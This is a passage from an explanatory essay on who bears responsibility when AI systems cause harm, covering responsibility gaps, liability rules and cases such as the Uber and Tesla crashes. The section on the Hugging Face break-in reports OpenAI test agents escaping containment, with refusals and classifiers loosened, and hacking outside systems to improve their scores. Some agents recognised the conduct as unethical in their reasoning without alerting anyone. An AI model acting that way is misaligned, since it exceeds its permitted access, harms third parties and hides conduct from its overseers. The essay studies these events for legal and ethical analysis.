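| Answer | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, the same for all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
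| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A transferred all of the AI system's share of the blame to the company. Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion. Participant C blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the author's share, which in many courts would reduce the author's compensation.

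Of the 97 usable answers in which participants had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) ended up giving a larger share of the blame to the victim, the user or both. These include answers from people like participant B, who only spread the AI's share evenly among the others, much as American courts often do when one defendant cannot pay. After allowing for this, the researchers found that blame had moved disproportionately to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure better measures how often companies benefited, because it leaves out changes that follow from simple arithmetic.

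Some of those 26 may also have been reasonable. The researchers wrote the kidnapping and diet cases so that the company did not contribute to the harm, and about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from these two cases. A juror who concluded that only the user or the victim was left to blame was not necessarily excusing a company that was at fault.

In the third phase, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned about joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any one defendant who is at fault. They rarely changed their findings enough to alter who would have to pay. Of the 258 answers from participants who learned a rule with a sharp cutoff, 10 crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

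The experiment is a limited guide to real trials. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, read one-paragraph summaries and decided alone, whereas jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together. The form also listed the AI system as a possible culprit, which real verdict forms do not, and this may have suggested the idea to some participants. Everyone received the same instruction between the first two phases, so without a comparison group that answered twice with no instruction, the researchers cannot tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

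Still, the results show a weakness in how critics use premise 4. One participant reasoned as the critics do: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Others shifted the machine's share of the blame to the person who had used it or the person it had hurt. Even if premise 4 rules out blaming the machine, a plaintiff still has to persuade the jury to blame the company.

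## Harm that nobody intended or foresaw

In many of the cases so far, some person or firm knew of the risk or could easily have discovered it. The responsibility claim is harder to defend when an AI system does something that its developer, deployer and user neither wanted nor expected. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed.

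### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has four main steps:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines have that control, because the maker fixes the machine's rules in advance.
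3. A learning machine acts on rules it has acquired from experience, and its maker cannot predict what they will be.
4. So when a learning machine causes harm because of something it has learned, neither its maker nor its operator is to blame.

Society then has to choose between banning such machines and accepting that sometimes nobody will be held responsible for what they do, as Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

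Step 3 needs some updating. Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning during use. Most of today's models do nearly all their learning before release, so the developer can test the finished product. But no engineer writes the model's rules, and an agent will meet situations that no test covered. The developer of the agent that deleted a neighbour's sales records might have tested it on a thousand servers without trying one that two businesses shared, but could easily have known that agents sometimes delete files on a mistaken assumption. Whether step 3 is true therefore depends on how precisely somebody has to predict a harm before we can blame them for it, and much of the later dispute is about this.

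Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can say they warned the army that it would pick its own targets. The officer who launched it did not pick this one, and punishing an aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for each death, and he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. His argument is weakest on the officer, because armies already hold commanders responsible for firing inaccurate artillery near a village, although no commander knows where each shell will land. Sparrow answered that holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the decision.

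Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people use the term for several different problems:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved understand the system too poorly to explain to those affected why it acted as it did.
- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get such an explanation from the institutions that use the system.
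- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or run a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated enough to carry it out.

Matthias's argument concerns the gap in culpability. The other three gaps can occur even when someone is clearly at fault. Dutch officials could not tell parents why the childcare model had given them a high score, yet the tax authority was plainly at fault for using nationality. A firm can also reduce these three gaps, for example by keeping good records of what its agents do, even if it cannot eliminate the gap in culpability.

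### Releasing an unpredictable system is a choice

The usual reply to Matthias relies on what philosophers call *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. We still blame the driver because we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving, which the driver controlled. Similarly, a company that cannot predict what its system will do still decides whether to release it, what access to give it and how closely to watch it. Its ignorance can even count against it, because a company that knows it cannot predict a powerful machine has good reason to be cautious.

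Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen something relevant when making it. Manuel Vargas's *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) argues that this is often doubtful, because people form habits and character traits years before anyone could guess what harm these would do. AI developers usually have a weaker excuse than the people in Vargas's examples, because they make their choices only months before the harm, often with test results in front of them. They also need only foresee the kind of harm, just as a drunk driver does not have to know which child will step into the road.

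But some harms cannot be traced back to anyone's fault. Suppose a hospital adopts a system for reading scans after careful trials in which the system missed fewer cancers than doctors did. It then misses one that any doctor would have seen. The hospital foresaw that the system would make some mistakes, but it was still right to adopt it, so nobody seems to be to blame for that patient's late diagnosis. Tracing defeats Matthias's argument as a general claim about learning machines, because it shows that unpredictability alone is a poor excuse, but it does not show that someone is always to blame.

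### Repair without blame

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a culprit. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that blame is only one of the ways people hold each other responsible. They also expect each other to explain their actions and put things right, and they can reasonably expect this of a developer that did nothing wrong.

Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) argues that this duty should fall on the people who design systems because of what Goetze calls *moral entanglement*. Parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window normally apologise and pay, even if they were watching the child as carefully as anyone could. Their connection to the child is close enough that it would be wrong to do nothing. Goetze thinks computing professionals are similarly connected to the systems they design, and so ought to take responsibility for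 harms those systems cause even when they are not to blame.

A research group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center makes a legal version of this proposal, using medieval English law on animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that the group compares a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian and a high-risk one to a pit bull. The owner would be responsible for the harm in both cases, but the high-risk system would be regulated more closely. The group compares dangerous systems that no identifiable person or organisation controls to wolves.

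The proposal is persuasive about who owes repair, but it gives up part of the responsibility claim. If a developer owes repair without deserving blame, critics can still call it answerable, but they can no longer accuse it of wrongdoing. Entanglement is also somewhat vague. The restaurant owner who gave the agent a password is entangled with the lost records too, and it is hard to tell from Goetze's account how much each party owes. Compensation will not satisfy everyone either. John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who suffer a serious harm want someone to punish, and that robots would leave them with a *retribution gap*. They may then pick a scapegoat, such as a junior employee who happened to be supervising the machine.

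### Whether the gap is a problem

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argued that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not said clearly when such gaps occur or shown why they would matter.

The second challenge is that society already copes, mostly through insurance, with harms that are nobody's fault, such as a house fire started by lightning or a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. If AI systems cause some accidents of this kind while preventing many more, those accidents may be acceptable. Compensation and good care could address anything the patient with the missed cancer loses by having no one to blame.

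Königs's view is convincing for a hospital that took proper care, but less so for a firm that can influence how much it knows. Excusing ignorance gives such a firm a reason not to look, as with the FTC's test for toolmakers. The view is therefore safest when combined with tracing, so that ignorance excuses a firm only if the firm made a reasonable effort to find out.

### An impossibility theorem

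Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems a gap is mathematically unavoidable. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and propose four conditions for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

- *Attributability*: only parties whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- *Foreseeability*: no party's share is larger than the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
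- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party's share is above some minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 100%.

The difficulty arises in loops that contain both people and AI agents. In their hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers, how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of members. They argue that for some outcomes no member can do better than a probability of 1 − A in predicting what the loop will produce. By the foreseeability condition, the shares then add up to at most n(1 − A). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

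A > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three with A at 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90%, so at least 10% falls to nobody. More oversight helps only if it reduces the agents' autonomy.

The result depends heavily on the foreseeability condition, which is much too strict. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. He could predict the death with a probability of only one in six, so the condition limits his share of the responsibility to about 17%. Nobody else contributed, so the other 83% would belong to nobody. Any rare outcome of a reckless act would produce the same gap, even without AI or a loop, which suggests that the condition is wrong.

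The proof also relies on the doubtful inference that someone who can learn little about an agent will predict the outcome badly. But a common outcome is easy to predict without knowing anything about the agent. If a lending system approves 95% of applications, someone who always predicts approval will be right 95% of the time.

Developers are missing from the loop as well. Tibebu and Shemtaga pick outcomes that depend only on the loop's members, so anyone outside it receives no share of responsibility. But the developer decided how the agents inside the loop respond to one another, and leaving out that earlier decision makes it impossible, by definition, to trace responsibility back to it. The paper also allows AI agents to bear shares, which premise 4 rules out. If only the doctor in the hospital loop can bear responsibility, the foreseeability condition leaves some of it unassigned at any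 level of autonomy above zero.

Even if the theorem holds, it covers few of the systems the paper describes. Tibebu and Shemtaga open with an AI system that moves ventilators between patients against the doctors' protocol, but their simplified model of that hospital scores 0.175, far below the limit of 0.667. Their financial trading model scores 0.621 and crosses the limit only after they raise the agents' autonomy. They chose these scores themselves. They also ran 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it resembles anything real.

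The theorem does not apply to liability without control. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that a society can keep highly autonomous agents and still assign all the responsibility if it drops the first two conditions. Strict liability usually requires dropping only the foreseeability condition, since the developer held liable did contribute to the harm. Courts have long held the keepers of wild animals liable on this basis.

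### The break-in at Hugging Face

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each step, as DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were apparently looking for data that would improve their scores. Some agents described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their recorded reasoning but did not try to alert anyone, according to a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This looks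 like the kind of case Matthias had in mind, since the behaviour appears to have come from training and no employee had chosen the target.

But OpenAI had made several decisions that affected the risk. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, it said that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", meaning they were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. It also ran the tests without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. In the lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The break-in followed on 10 and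 11 July.

Reducing the refusals was defensible. A developer needs to know how dangerous its models are, and it learns little from a model that refuses every hacking task. But the decision made containment more important, because refusals might have stopped an agent that got out. OpenAI may not have guessed that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but it could have foreseen this kind of harm, since a hacking test measures how well a model can gain unauthorised access to computers.

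If the timeline is right, resuming the tests is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had seen part of its own test environment compromised. How much blame it deserves depends on what its staff understood between 5 and 7 July. If they knew that agents had caused the problem and could do so again, the case for a culpability gap is very weak. If they thought they had fixed an ordinary fault, they may have been careless without being reckless.

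DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, because the system was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it after the containment failed. He is right about where to look for the failure, but the system's objective is weaker evidence than he suggests. A salesman who burgles a competitor to meet his target is also pursuing his employer's objective, and we would still say he had exceeded his instructions. OpenAI is answerable because it set the objective, loosened the restraints and chose the containment.

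The other kinds of gap fit this case better than the first. OpenAI and METR each published an account on 26 August explaining what had happened, which did much to close the moral accountability gap. An active responsibility gap probably existed beforehand, since nobody with the authority to stop the tests did enough to prevent an escape.

Hugging Face has sought repair from OpenAI without proving blame. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes its request for $100 million and full records of the agents' actions. OpenAI did not publicly commit to either, and without a lawsuit or a regulator's order, nothing compelled it to. Goetze may be right that developers ought to repair harm they did not intend, but a moral duty of that size needs to be legally enforceable. The break-in was closer to the Harvard group's pit bull scenario than to the wolf scenario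 Farrar likens it to. OpenAI admitted the agents were its own, so Hugging Face knew whom to ask for repair.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue*. By 24 August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI. Some of these failures may have happened before OpenAI's announcement, so they do not show that anyone ignored a warning. But they make surprise a poor excuse for future failures. The law professor Ryan Calo makes this point in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by eNCA, saying that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

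### Why hacking laws may reach no one

A company can deserve blame for harm without being criminally liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in an article quoted by eNCA that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Before a court makes an employer pay for an employee's act, it must find that the employee committed a legal wrong. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that today's AI agents cannot commit a legal wrong because they have no legal duties to violate. Since the employees did not intend the harm either, there is no wrongdoer whose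 act the company must answer for.

Prosecutors can also charge someone who acts through others. If a woman tricks a courier into delivering a bomb, the courier is an *innocent agent* and the law treats her as the bomber. A user who orders an AI agent to hack a bank could be guilty by similar reasoning. But this reasoning works only if the person behind the act intended it.

Krook describes how the problem could spread beyond computers. A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it through a crime, hiring people online to do the physical work. Each person does one small job without knowing the plan. The workers have no criminal intent, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the agent cannot legally have a guilty mind. Krook proposes closing this gap in liability with strict liability offences for some risks, and would make developers liable for systemic risks.

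Where nobody intended the harm, a prosecutor might in some cases be able to rely on recklessness. Calo thinks a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. OpenAI's known conduct probably does not meet that demanding standard. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and may not clearly cover someone who releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

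None of this supports Matthias. Legislatures wrote the intent requirement with human hackers in mind, partly to avoid convicting people who access the wrong system by accident. They could add an offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous agent, and the incident has already prompted bills in Congress. Civil claims for carelessness do not require intent. Still, liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Anthropic itself has warned (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

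### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that his company would not take legal action for the time being. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

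LASST relies on California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. It also cites section 1714.46, California's bar on the autonomy defence, but that section is of limited help because LASST still has to prove that somebody acted knowingly.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes two ways LASST could argue that the access was knowing. The first is that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission. Their recorded reasoning gives this some support, but a court would have to accept that software can know things in the legal sense, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only humans are answerable. The second is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful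 blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and avoiding confirming it. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is probably LASST's best evidence for this, but it may not be enough.

LASST also has to show that it was harmed. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a broadly similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, but a court could still dismiss LASST's case for failing to show harm, without considering who is responsible for the agents.

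LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. But the word "knowingly" could limit the order's effect, because OpenAI could say it had obeyed if agents escaped again and no one at the company had known they would.

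OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case was still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling.

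## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but most AI products pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Even if developers and deployers are responsible when one of those products causes harm, the victim still has to find out which of them did something wrong, and a court has to decide how much each one owes.

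The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone answerable when many people contributed to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, writing about public officials. Unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame, several people may well be to blame, but outsiders cannot tell which, and each can blame the others.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

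In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making it harder to hold people to account and described four barriers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied the list to machine learning.

Software has always involved *many hands*, because companies divide the work among teams and build on other people's programs. Machine learning adds more, since one group decides what a model should predict and collects the data, another trains the model, and another monitors it in use. Many firms also start from a general-purpose model that a larger company trained. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing a harm through these stages is a solvable technical problem, and they suggest auditing each stage separately. That seems right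 for anyone who has the records, but victims seldom have them.

Programmers have long called bugs inevitable, which makes a mistake look like bad luck. Machine learning strengthens this excuse because even good models make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses one patient's tumour, the developers can call this an unavoidable error. If someone complains about the overall error rate, the developers can reply that the system performs as promised. Both statements may be true, but neither excuses developers who skipped an easy second check on doubtful scans.

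The *computer as scapegoat* means blaming the machine instead of the people behind it, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A firm can also blame mathematics. In 2016 journalists reported that a tool for predicting which defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that definitions of fairness conflict and that the tool satisfied one of them. The definitions do conflict, but Northpointe still chose which one to satisfy.

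*Ownership without liability* describes companies that claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, typically in terms of service that few customers read. Trade secrecy also makes the problem of many hands worse, since a company can often withhold its records from people trying to trace a fault.

These barriers can weaken. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists developed ways to reduce discrimination when they could have dismissed it as an inevitable result of biased data. A developer that ignores those methods has less of an excuse than before.

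### One mistake along a supply chain

An *AI supply chain* is the series of organisations that each supply part of an AI product. Suppose an AI company trains a general language model. A software firm adapts it to answer questions about electrical work, and a chain of electrical shops offers the resulting assistant in its app. A self-employed electrician asks the assistant which cable to use for a car charger in a customer's garage. It recommends one that is too thin, and he installs it. The cable overheats and starts a fire that costs the homeowner $100,000. She had noticed a burning smell the day before but kept charging her car.

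The AI company and the software firm are developers, the shops are deployers, and the electrician is the user. They differ in what they know and what they can change.

The AI company knows how often its model makes mistakes on general tests, and that the model can be confidently wrong. It sells access to thousands of firms, so it probably doesn't know that anyone is asking about cables. It can improve the model, which would help every product built on it, and tell customers which uses the model is unfit for. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a developer that leaves the intended use vague may share the blame when a customer uses the model badly. The company's contract will probably disclaim accuracy and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. It may also make the software firm *indemnify* the AI company, which means covering its losses if someone else sues.

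The software firm knows what the assistant is for. The correct answers to cable questions are in published tables, so the firm could test the assistant on a few hundred questions or make it consult the tables every time. But the firm cannot see how the AI company trained the model, and an update to the model may change the assistant's answers without warning. The firm had to accept the AI company's terms to get access, so it will try to pass the risk on to the shops.

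The shops receive the complaints. If two electricians had reported the same bad advice a month earlier, the shops would have known about the danger before either developer did. The shops can't retrain the model, but they can withdraw the assistant or limit it to finding products. Under their app's terms, its answers are for information only.

The electrician knows the garage and has the training to check a cable size in a few minutes. He cannot know how often the assistant is wrong, and he accepted the app's terms by tapping a button.

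The contracts between these companies can decide which of them finally bears the cost, but they generally cannot take away the right to sue from someone who never signed them, such as the homeowner. They also don't change who was at fault. A software firm that skipped an obvious test was just as careless even if the shops had agreed to pay for the consequences. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company that gave it can afford to pay, and the company that had to sign it is often the weakest in the chain.

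The AI company could prevent the most errors overall, though it knew the least about this one. The electrician could prevent only his own mistakes, despite knowing the job best. The software firm and the shops chose a dangerous use for the model and could have tested it cheaply, so they probably deserve more blame than the AI company, unless it had ignored a specific warning. A court would need evidence from all of them to reach that conclusion, although it may have less to work out under a statute that assigns duties to each role. The roles can also overlap, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, where a vendor may have taken on an employer's duties.

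### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had limited control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. This person is usually the nearest operator. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. Within two weeks, a newspaper announced that human error was mainly responsible. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage without shutting down the reactor to fix it. The operators made the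 accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and decided to keep the plant running.

Flying poses a similar problem. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for operating an aircraft, even if software controls it for most of the flight. People who supervise automation tend to lose concentration, and their skills decline. This makes it hard for them to take back control suddenly, a difficulty engineers call the *handoff problem*. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew's mistakes led to a crash that killed all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them on that model, but the ones on that aircraft had not yet been replaced.

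Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software fault, the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame, after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when reporters and officials need an explanation before investigators have one.

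According to an essay published by AIhub, operators also correct many of a system's errors before anyone notices, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. If so, a good safety record may partly reflect the work of the same operators who will be blamed when an accident happens.

The idea of a moral crumple zone is useful but easy to apply too broadly. Some operators are careless, and calling them a crumple zone does not show that they were careful. Elish's definition covers only people with limited control, so in each case someone has to establish how much control the operator had.

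### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so could only make a crash less severe, and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

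Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car and rarely monitored its operators' behavior, although it had the means to.

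The agency identifies causes and, under its own rules, does not assign blame. US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). A prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that with a single employee in the car, such a crash was bound to happen. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

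Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She could have braked, and she was watching a screen, or at least had one playing beside her. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, made it harder by removing her colleague, and hardly checked whether she was doing it. Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, long before investigators had explained what the software did. Both Vasquez and Uber seem to deserve substantial blame, and prosecuting only her gave Uber little reason to change its practices.

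### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami was able to divide the blame for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that type of road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously hurt.

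In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out what each side had known. McGee admitted he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had data showing that McGee often paid too little attention. In the three months he owned the car, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of it. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on elsewhere. On the day of the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee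 about them or apply its emergency brakes.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The $329 million figure in *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* consists of $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of its 33% share of the compensation (about $42.6 million) and all of the punitive damages, because their purpose was to punish Tesla.

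Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone caused the injuries. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed.

Business groups supported the appeal in July in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that these were not standard in 2019, that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause collisions when false alarms trigger it, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. They warn that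 companies will stop adding safety features if each one creates a duty to add more.

The reply is weak on whether Tesla could have blocked Autopilot there. The car already recognised the type of road, since it applied a lower speed limit, and since 2017 Cadillac had sold a system that worked only on certain roads and had a driver-facing camera. The reply is much stronger on causation. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that his phone might have distracted him anyway. The jury could reasonably believe that Autopilot had made him complacent, but nobody can know what he would have done in a car without it.

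The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes their brief). The cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

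The verdict is a partial exception to Elish's pattern, because the jury put most of the blame on the driver but also held Tesla responsible. Cooper and colleagues had warned that companies could make the user a scapegoat, and named Tesla as an example. The jury evidently thought that Tesla could be at fault for making Autopilot easy to misuse, even when a driver did misuse it.

### When one party cannot pay

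Tesla paid only for its share of the fault because Florida generally uses *several liability*, under which each defendant owes only its own percentage. Under *joint and several liability*, any one defendant may have to pay all the compensation and then try to recover the others' shares. Under that rule, Tesla could have owed up to $86 million more in compensation, less some credit for what McGee had already paid.

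The choice of rule matters most when someone at fault cannot pay. Suppose a jury finds the homeowner 10% at fault for the garage fire, the software firm 30%, the shops 40% and the electrician 20%. It clears the AI company, which had warned customers to test the model before using it for safety advice. The electrician has no insurance and cannot pay.

| Party | Share of fault | Cost under several liability | Cost under joint and several liability |
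|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner (victim) | 10% | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Software firm (developer) | 30% | $30,000 | $38,571 |
| Shops (deployer) | 40% | $40,000 | $51,429 |
| Electrician (user) | 20% | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, the homeowner recovers $30,000 from the software firm and $40,000 from the shops, for a total of $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she recovers $90,000, everything except her own 10%. The figures in the last column apply if the two companies split the electrician's unpaid $20,000 in proportion to their fault, three parts to four. But she can initially demand the whole $90,000 from either company.

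Several liability seems to match the responsibility claim, because each company pays for its own share of the blame. But it is unfair to the homeowner, who bears three times her share because the electrician cannot pay. Victims also lose money under this rule when a user becomes a moral crumple zone. If the shops' lawyers persuade the jury to shift 20 percentage points of the blame from the shops to the electrician, the homeowner's recovery drops from $70,000 to $50,000. Under joint and several liability, she would still receive $90,000. Companies therefore have more to gain under several liability from blaming users, who are often the people least able to pay. Some mock jurors shifted blame in much the same way when told to leave an AI system out of their findings.

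Joint and several liability is unfair to defendants. If the shops went bankrupt too, the software firm would have to pay $90,000 for a fire that the jury thought was only 30% its fault. The rule also gives victims a reason to sue the richest company they can find, and in some courts a developer that was barely at fault could have to pay most of the damages. That might discourage developers from supplying small firms or giving models away.

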